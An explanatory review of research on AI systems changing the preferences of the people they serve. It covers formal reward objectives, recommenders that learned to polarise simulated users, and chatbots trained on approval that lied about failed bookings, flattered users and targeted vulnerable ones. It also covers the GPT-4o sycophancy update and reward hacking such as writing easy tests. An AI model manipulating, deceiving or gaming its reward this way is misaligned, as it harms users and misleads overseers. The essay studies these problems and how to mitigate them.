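Carroll and colleagues often call a person in one cognitive state a "self". Each self can score any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice after a good lunch can score what the assistant does when she is hungry. If no single policy is best according to every self the person could become, the model is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide whose scores count.

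The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over how the person's cognitive states would develop if the system always did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence when every optimal policy under it changes this evolution, even as a side effect. The assistant that lists restaurants alphabetically therefore has an incentive for influence if its objective rewards only the listing, even though it gains nothing from the tastes it creates.

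### Bob's scores over one, two and three steps

In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, there are two selves and two actions. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his original one. The paper's appendix gives scores for inaction in the mathematically identical case of Diana and her AI trainer, so the full set for Bob is:

| | Original Bob | Influenced Bob |
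|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Bob starts in his original state. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the self he is when the step begins. *Final reward* scores every step by the self he ends up as, and *initial reward* scores every step by the self he started as. The totals for always influencing him and for always doing nothing are:

| Steps | Real-time: influence / nothing | Final: influence / nothing | Initial: influence / nothing |
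|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 / 10 | 100 / 10 | −100 / 10 |
| 2 | 0 / 20 | 200 / 20 | −200 / 20 |
| 3 | 100 / 30 | 300 / 30 | −300 / 30 |

Switching between the two actions never beats the better of these totals. Under final reward, influence wins immediately, because a single step is enough to create a self who approves of it. Under initial reward it never wins. Under real-time reward, the first act of influence costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so H steps of influence are worth 100 × (H − 2), against 10 × H for doing nothing. Influence therefore wins from three steps onwards. (One of the paper's appendix tables has it winning from two, but the scores give 0 against 20, and the main text also says three.)

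A defender of real-time reward could say that if turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist were so bad, original Bob should have scored it at −10,000 rather than −100, given the long future ahead of him. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to cancel this out, and original Bob could lower his again, without end. The sum makes sense only if the two selves' scores are on a common scale, which Pettigrew's weighted sum also requires.

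Maximizing real-time reward can even mean influencing a person when both their original and influenced selves prefer inaction. In another of the paper's examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. The best policy is to influence the person twice and then do nothing, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 because the influenced self scores both actions higher.

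Developers still have to choose an objective even if they use an ordinary decision process and treat Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues prove that once developers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary decision process in which the state records everything that has happened and the system receives the whole score at the end. If developers just let the score depend on Bob's current state of mind, the most natural reading is that they have chosen real-time reward.

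### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward does well in Bob's case only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him more. If he then has a moment of doubt and by chance goes back to disliking them, the system would influence him to believe them again, because it still uses the conspiracy theorist's scores. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because the system has kept him in the same state of mind and he will probably report the same preferences. A therapy chatbot could similarly keep a client from questioning unhealthy habits of thought that the client endorsed at the start.

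A system scored by initial reward can gain from changing a person's preferences, even though its score ignores the change. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he hates it.

By Derek's initial scores, the best policy is to get him writing and encourage him endlessly. The objective doesn't reward changing his preferences, but this policy changes them anyway, because living as a poet makes him stop wanting that life. He then scores his life at −10 a step. The best policy would be the same if that score were −1,000, since initial reward never uses the scores he gives after he changes. Carroll and colleagues count this as a bad result but accept that readers may disagree. Derek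 wanted to write whether or not it made him happy, so someone could argue that the assistant is only doing what he wanted.

The argument is harder to make for Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. His initial self scores the result at 0, the best possible, because he is drinking the amount he wanted to. But his new self scores it at −5, because he is missing his new target and worrying about it.

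### The eight objectives

In the table below, r_θ(t) is the score that self θ gives to step t. The self at the start is θ₀, the self at step t is θₜ, and the self after the last of H steps is θ_H. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the system maximises the sum's expected value. Bob and Derek both start in their original states, and Bob's case lasts at least three steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
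|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_θₜ(t) | Influence him | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Σ r_θ_H(t) | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | Σ r_θ₀(t) | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ, given inaction) × r_θ(t) | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_θₜ(t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Do nothing | Do nothing |
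| Myopic reward | r_θₜ(t) for the next step only | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_θ*(t), where θ* is a self that the developers choose | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: no self may do worse than under inaction, and no self can gain further without another losing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under final reward, the best policy for Derek is an odd one: keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. This is presumably because stopping brings back the ambitious Derek, who looks back on the poetry with approval. The policy leaves him unhappy for nearly the whole period.

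Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. It avoids lock-in when people would have changed anyway. For example, if Bob would have drifted away from conspiracy theories over a year, the system gradually stops catering to his interest in them. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so he gets the same endless encouragement as under initial reward. This objective also doesn't help people whose preferences would turn out badly without the system.

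The constrained version excludes every policy that would alter how the person's reward functions develop. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also stop an assistant from teaching anyone to enjoy music. Myopic reward ignores the future, so in Bob's case the system never reaches the steps where influence would increase reward. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because his ambitious self likes the first step, and it would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already were one.

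Developers could get both cases right with privileged reward by choosing original Bob and the unhappy poet, but they would need to know in advance which self to trust. Choosing a self also doesn't prevent influence, because privileging the ambitious Derek again leads the AI to encourage him.

### Why ParetoUD often permits nothing

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow good influence without having to say what makes influence good. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if

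EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total by the scores of self θ, and a self is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Each self only compares its own totals, so the selves' scores don't need a common scale.

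ParetoUD works in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career and rules out doing nothing.

In Bob's case, every act of influence lowers his original self's score by 110 points, from +10 to −100. This loss rules out influence, however much influenced Bob would gain. A loss to Derek's unhappy self can rule out poetry in the same way. Inaction always passes the test because it is the baseline for comparison, so it is what remains when the selves disagree.

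Selves who may never exist also have a veto. Suppose an assistant could teach Alice to check the sources of health claims, and she would welcome this. If some other policy could turn her into someone who follows a quack and hates fact-checking, that possible self counts as reachable and can block the lessons, even if the assistant would never adopt that policy. The better a system can manipulate people, the more possible selves have to agree before it may help them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, its developers should reconsider whether to build it, but many good tutors would also fail this test.

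ParetoUD can also permit too much. According to the paper's table of results, it allows the assistant to make Charlie anxious about dehydration, which Carroll and colleagues label hard to assess. The likely reason is that each self compares one unit of water with two while its own level of anxiety is held fixed, and every self prefers two. The harm lies in *becoming* anxious, which comparisons within each self leave out.

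### Matching the objectives to current training methods

Carroll and colleagues also ask which of these objectives existing methods resemble. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning resemble real-time reward, because they record clicks from users in whatever state of mind they are in when they click. Learning a user's preferences once, and then training an assistant over long simulated conversations to satisfy them, is close to initial reward. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which aims at what people would want under better conditions, is a form of privileged reward.

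These matches are interpretations. The best evidence is that standard RLHF for language models matches two different objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is one word or word fragment, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the response after reading all of it, and by then it may have changed their mind. If a step is a whole turn in the conversation, the same training resembles myopic reward, because it optimizes only one step ahead. In Bob's case, final reward makes influence attractive and myopic reward doesn't. Carroll and colleagues admit that the first reading stretches the idea of a preference change.

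Their matches depend on three simplifying assumptions: the system's observations reveal the person's cognitive state, people in the same cognitive state change in the same way, and training covers the full range of situations and selves. The rater is also often a stranger reading someone else's conversation. The system's incentive is then to influence the rater, and any effect on users is indirect.

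If the assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the preferences of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues treat this mixture as an arbitrary privileged reward and doubt that it would happen to strike the right balance between selves, so they consider their matches generous to current methods. They are probably right that an accidental mixture won't be a good one, but this doesn't show in which direction it would influence people, or how strongly. The matches are therefore more useful as a guide to what to test for than as evidence of what deployed systems do.

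### Education and indoctrination in the same model

Suppose a tutor pushes a bored pupil to read history, and a recruiter pushes another bored pupil to read a cult's pamphlets. Both pupils score the pushing at −100 at first and +100 once they are absorbed, and both lose interest when the pushing stops. If they also give being left alone the same scores as Bob does, the two cases are the same DR-MDP. Any objective that uses only the scores and transitions must yield the same recommendation for both.

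Carroll and colleagues make this argument with Bob and Diana. They suppose that the right answer is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. A developer could easily write a separate objective for each. But if a single system might interact with either of them and can't detect which, no general objective would make it behave correctly in both cases. A social media feed is in roughly this position, since it affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

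The two cases are identical in the model because it leaves out facts that distinguish them. The history book is mostly true and invites argument, whereas the pamphlet is false and tells its reader to avoid doubters. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this criticism, but they expect it to be very hard to put everything relevant into the states and scores. Somebody would also have to say which facts about a change make it acceptable, a question that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open too.

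### Assumptions and extensions

The model assumes that developers know every reward function and how each action changes the person. Carroll and colleagues say this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. That is a fair defence of the philosophical result, but it doesn't help anyone build a system. They suggest obtaining the knowledge by collecting data from many people in many states of mind, assuming that people in the same state will change in the same way. But to learn how conspiracy theories change people like Bob, someone would have to observe such people after they had seen some.

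The model also needs a meaningful inaction policy. For a recommender, inaction could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts or having no platform at all, and each would give people a different natural evolution. ParetoUD is especially sensitive to this choice because it requires only that no self does worse than under inaction. If the developers pick a harmful baseline, a slightly less harmful policy can satisfy ParetoUD.

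The model includes only selves that the person could become. This leaves out the fully informed selves of idealised-preference theories, because nobody can become one. Developers could add one, but under ParetoUD that self would just be one more with a veto.

The model also has no direct way to represent meta-preferences. R_θ scores actions and their results in the world, but it has no term for the change from one self to another, so Giang's wish to become a little less serious can show up only as a high score for evenings with Gail. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score these changes directly. That might distinguish Diana, who may want to become someone who exercises, from Bob, who presumably never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist.

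Kanwal and Tran make one such meta-preference explicit, a limit on how much a system may change someone. At each step they measure the distance d between the preferences they would expect under the system and those they would expect under a baseline policy. The distances must satisfy

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H ≤ B

where B is a total budget for influence, and a second limit applies to the shift in any single step. A budget of zero would be roughly the constrained real-time objective, so a larger one allows some of the teaching that the constraint forbids. But distance has no direction. The history pupil and the cult pupil may have moved equally far, so the budget limits how much harm influence can do without telling the system which influence to prefer.

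Some preferences concern a sequence of events. Alice might be happy with a burger once a week but not every day, and a score for a single burger can express this only if the state also records what she ate earlier. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) discusses such preferences and notes that DR-MDPs resemble reward machines, which track past events and change the reward accordingly. A reward machine could express Alice's preference about burgers, but if her preferences change, developers would still have to decide which of them the reward machine should reflect.

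Bob is also unrealistically passive, since he reacts to the system but never tries to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who does try to steer it. Her deliberate side decides whether to open a recommended item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. She plans ahead, so she can skip something tempting today to train the algorithm not to offer it tomorrow. How well this works depends on how much she cares about future rewards. Her two sides are in conflict, but neither changes. Bob could use the same foresight to keep conspiracy theories out of his feed, but if the system converted him anyway, he would use that foresight to get more of them.

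## How learning systems come to change the people they serve

A formal model can show which objectives reward influence, but whether a system learns to influence people also depends on how its developers train it. Suppose a company judges its news app by how often it correctly predicts which story a reader will open. The app is right 90% of the time about the half of its readers who have steady habits and 50% of the time about the erratic half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. It could improve by learning more about the erratic readers. But it would also reach 90% if it bored them until they left, or got them so absorbed in one topic that they became as predictable as the others.

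*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in the data or people it encounters. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended. For example, a collision alarm changes the data it receives by making drivers brake, which is its purpose. The shift caused by the news app is a problem because its makers wanted better predictions about the readers they already had, but the only objective they gave it was accuracy.

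### Incentives that ordinary training hides

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to run together:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

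The news app has an incentive to drive erratic readers away. This incentive stays hidden if training uses only the error on the current reader, because the benefit of losing a reader comes later. Even when training reveals the incentive, the system may not act on it if it is too hard to work out which stories put people off.

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests. In one of them, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A stops varying at the next step and becomes exactly zero. B has a variance of 1, and A normally has a variance of σ². With squared error as the measure, a prediction of 0.5 for B has these expected effects:

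- cost now: (1 + 0.5²) − 1 = 0.25
- saving at the next step: σ² − 0 = σ²

The bad prediction therefore lowers the total error over two steps whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² were 1, a learner that always predicted zero would have an average error of 2 per step, while one that kept predicting just over 0.5 for B would soon reduce its average to about 1.25. A learner passes the test if it predicts zero anyway.

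The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a bad sign here because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later situation, as a recommender might give up a click today to make a reader more predictable tomorrow.

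Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations with short intervals often failed, even though the scoring and each learner's own training method hadn't changed. No single learner was looking ahead, but one that happened to have been cooperating was already benefiting when the outer loop compared scores, so the outer loop copied it.

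Populations failed even when the outer loop compared scores after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation correlates with high scores and the outer loop selects for it. Q-learning, a standard method with no outer loop, failed because of the same correlation in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Setting a system to ignore the future evidently does not ensure that it will.

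Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up reward by cooperating leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with comparisons after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

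Context swapping failed in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article always raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. Typically, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. Context swapping did not significantly change any of these effects. The researchers think it was unsuitable because the copies of the simulation drift apart, so a recommender that has adapted to one set of users is moved to a quite different set.

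The simulation shows that a change in training method can make the shift in users larger. It can't show that news services change people, since the researchers built that effect in, and recommenders given ordinary training changed users too. Population-based training increased the shift only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it caused less shift than ordinary training, perhaps because weak learners couldn't make use of the incentive.

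Hiding an incentive doesn't rule out influence. The news app might still change its readers with a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues don't object to that.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Krueger and colleagues' learners were supposed to ignore the future, but developers who use reinforcement learning for recommendations usually want the system to consider it, because the method's advantage is that it can take later clicks into account. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests what such a system does when it can make users more partisan.

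Their recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

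Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces immediate clicks by 0.3 on average. With 15 left-wing articles still to come, doing so increases the expected total number of clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than two percentage points.

The recommender learned to do this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user's side, and most of the second quarter showing articles from the other side. In the second half it recommended what the now more partisan user wanted. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and on types of user absent from its training. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it recommended what they already liked.

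More surprisingly, polarising people brought in few extra clicks. A crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many. Yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy. A developer who looked only at total clicks would have had no reason to suspect one system more than the other.

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract, with five users, three sources and one simple rule of opinion change. They also used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, whereas large recommenders use deep learning, which has no such guarantee. So the experiment shows that a recommender *can* discover and use such an effect if it exists.

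### Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot has more ways to win approval than a news app, because it can flatter, lie or leave things out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users to see which of these tactics the chatbots would learn.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers counted each conversation in the top-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-up from users and each in the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle.

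Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users the booking had gone through. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. It left out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful, and as a therapist it encouraged clients who wanted permission to drink, gamble or steal.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought that was unrealistic for therapy, where many clients would prefer hard truths, so they reduced the proportion of users who rewarded harmful answers to as little as 2%. The chatbot received notes describing these users as gullible or too dependent on it. It learned to encourage the harmful behaviour of that 2% while giving the others sensible advice.

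Such a small group is enough because the system can encourage its members without encouraging anyone else. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.86 points. Encouraging only the vulnerable users would change it by 0.02 × 4 = +0.08 points. This gain is small, but no other user's rating falls, so training for higher ratings would not discourage the behavior.

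The chatbot could identify vulnerable users without being told who was gullible. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, it learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand, it relied on how people replied. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, but also in 20% of those with others.

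Targeting makes the problem easy to miss. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful reduced the problem in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to replace lies with subtler ways of talking people out of travelling, such as mentioning the weather.

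This is a 2024 laboratory result with simulated users. The researchers decided how the vulnerable users would react, and in the booking setting the tool always failed. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. They don't call this "tampering", because they think the chatbot was mostly exploiting weaknesses users already had, not changing their preferences in a lasting way. When they tried training over longer conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much. It's still unclear whether a chatbot would learn to *create* vulnerable users if better methods could reward it for doing so.

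Later work supports the claim that real feedback is easy to game, though in milder ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions began saying goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2%, and to 2.8% when training gave the reactions more weight. It said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which probably explains the goodbyes. People also tend not to reward clarifying questions, so a model trained on their ratings would learn to give a long answer instead of asking what they meant.

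The *CharacterFlywheel* team concluded that such ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This is more cautious, but ranking still selects for answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that picking the best of N answers selects more strongly for high scores as N grows.

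### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

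The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen the chatbot's memory of users worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither this account nor the shorter one before it reports a test of the update without the new signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

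Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The company followed the users' judgement and released it. This was rather like an outer loop run by people, since the company compared two versions and kept the one that won more approval. That choice would have favoured a more flattering model even if the ratings had played no part in training.

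OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help if people tire of flattery. But it also rewards the system for lasting changes in users that raise their satisfaction, which a thumbs-up on a single answer mostly doesn't. Alice's assistant was trained on long-term satisfaction, and it learned to make her content with eating badly.

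### Evidence about deployed recommenders

In the simulations and in the GPT-4o episode, the score depended on how people reacted, and some process kept whatever scored best. That process might be an update to one model, the copying of successful learners, or a decision to launch, and none of these requires anyone to intend to influence users. Large recommenders meet the same two conditions. This makes it reasonable to suspect that they have learned to change people because doing so raises their scores, but it doesn't establish that they have.

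The trial of X's feed doesn't establish it either. The algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, but it might have done so even if changing people's views had brought no reward, for example if conservative posts happened to attract the most attention. Kasirzadeh and Evans set a stricter standard, under which a recommender exploits its users' changeability only if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. They could meet this standard in a simulation by including centrists, who couldn't be polarised, but nobody can switch off the influence of recommendations on real people.

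Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating people, but cautioned that this didn't prove such manipulation was happening, or even possible, on real platforms. A platform could look for evidence by running two recommenders that differ only in whether their training rewards later clicks. If users of the one rewarded for later clicks became steadily easier to predict, and a new model that hadn't been trained on their data could also predict them better, the improvement would have come from changes in the users rather than from what the recommender had learned about them.

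## Removing the incentive to change preferences

A platform may be unable to tell whether its recommender has learned to change people's preferences, but its developers could still try to train it so that changing them doesn't raise its score. Researchers have proposed three ways to do this: make the system ignore the future, leave the effects of changed preferences out of its score, or predict how it will change preferences and penalise it for that.

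### Shortening the horizon

A system's horizon is the number of future steps that count towards its score. In Bob's case, influence under real-time reward paid off only from the third step, so a recommender with a horizon of two would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can have three effects, and one of them makes harmful influence more likely:

- It puts some influence out of reach. If it takes ten steps to talk someone into a belief, a system trained over five steps can't learn to do it.
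- It makes influence less worthwhile. Changing someone often costs reward at first, and a short horizon may end before the system recovers that cost.
- It hides the long-term costs of influence, so a system may do something that a longer view would rule out.

One theorem applies to a simple case where a single action permanently switches a person from one reward function to another and nothing happens by chance. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then every optimal policy under real-time reward influences the person when the horizon is long enough. This holds even if changing the person loses reward at first, because the loss happens once and the system gains at every later step. For example, if changing a reader loses 100 clicks and then brings in one extra click a day, the system makes up the loss in 100 days, and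 a loss of 1,000 clicks would take 1,000 days.

Clickbait shows how a short horizon can cause harm. Suppose a user who trusts a news app gives a good article 5 points and a clickbait article 8, but one clickbait article leaves her so disillusioned that she gives every later article 2. A system that counts only the next step chooses clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over three steps, starting with clickbait scores 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, while three good articles score 15. The best plan is two good articles and then clickbait, which scores 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, because her disillusionment only affects scores after the third step, which aren't counted. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the best policy under real-time reward also saves the clickbait for the last step. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

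The right horizon therefore depends on whether people harmed by the system's influence come to resent it and give lower scores, or come to like it and give higher ones. A longer horizon discourages clickbait because disillusioned users eventually give lower scores. But it also encourages the system to convert Bob to the conspiracy theories, because he gives higher scores once he believes them.

### Relying on an overseer's foresight

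A short horizon also makes a system less useful, because it can't learn to give something up now for a larger benefit later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore this foresight while keeping the horizon short. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximises only

r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the results. In the clickbait example, an overseer who expected users to become disillusioned could give clickbait an approval score of −6 and a good article 0. Clickbait would then total 2, against 5 for the good article.

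The experiments were about *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded when it passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. Its scores rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA and the same rewards, the model's scores were lower but its programs were better. Easy tests raise the score only at the next step, when the model writes the program, and MONA doesn't reward the test-writing step for that later gain.

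*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits another of the original tests, a grid game where the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA agent's approval came from a perfect overseer, however. When Heath used a learned overseer instead, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These were short pilot runs, mostly with one run per setting.

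These experiments didn't involve anyone whose preferences could change, and the method would face further problems if they did. It doesn't prevent a system from winning approval within a single step, so a chatbot could still learn to flatter people in each reply. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the system keeps an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval. If Alice is both the user and the overseer, her assistant can gain by talking her into approving of its advice. The overseer can't safely base approval on outcomes either, because reward hacking returned when the researchers based it on how a fixed model went on to finish a task. Similarly, approving of recommendations because users ended up satisfied could bring back the incentive to make users easy to satisfy.

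The overseer must therefore predict whether a change in someone would be good for them, which is the judgement developers hoped to avoid. Heath suggests content recommendation as a future test and says "genuine user value" would be hard to capture. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited and the method can rule out good strategies the overseer doesn't understand.

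### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting a system plan ahead without rewarding it for certain effects. The paper focuses on *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to score and easy to harm by deliberate action. People's political views are an example. It would be hard to write down which views a company's users should have, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage.

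To see whether a system gains by changing a delicate state, they draw a *causal influence diagram*. It has nodes for the system's decisions, for its rewards and for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. A simple diagram for a news app has two routes from a recommendation to clicks:

- recommendation → today's click
- recommendation → the reader's preferences → later clicks

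The app has an *instrumental control incentive* over the reader's preferences if being able to set them separately would change the score it could achieve. Such an incentive is possible when a path of arrows in the diagram runs from the decision, through the preferences, to a reward, as the path to later clicks does.

The proposed solution, a *path-specific objective*, scores the system as if that path didn't exist. Developers choose a default action, such as recommending a random article, and estimate how the reader's preferences would have developed after it. They then score each possible recommendation a by

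U(a, Z_default)

where U is the total reward and Z_default is the delicate state as it would have developed under the default. The real effect of the recommendation on the reader's preferences drops out, so the system gains nothing from it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to push. Under the path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, whatever it does. Pushing and then taking the short path scores 0, so the agent takes the long path for 1 point.

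The agent doesn't protect the person, though. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes them in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases. A recommender that worked this way would adapt to people whose tastes had changed for other reasons, and so avoid reward lock-in. But if Bob came to believe conspiracy theories by accident, it would start recommending them to him.

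The researchers then tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where showing people a topic always increased their interest in it. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They tested three defaults: interests stayed as they were at the start, developed as they would under random recommendations, or shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. All three slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Context swapping slowed this change at first but led to more of it in the end.

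Interests still changed under all three defaults, and even a random recommender changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which changes their interests faster, whether or not it has an incentive to change them. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because people already deal with influences from many directions. But they also point out that the content someone finds most interesting might happen to be what would radicalise them, in which case a recommender could radicalise Bob just by trying to get today's click.

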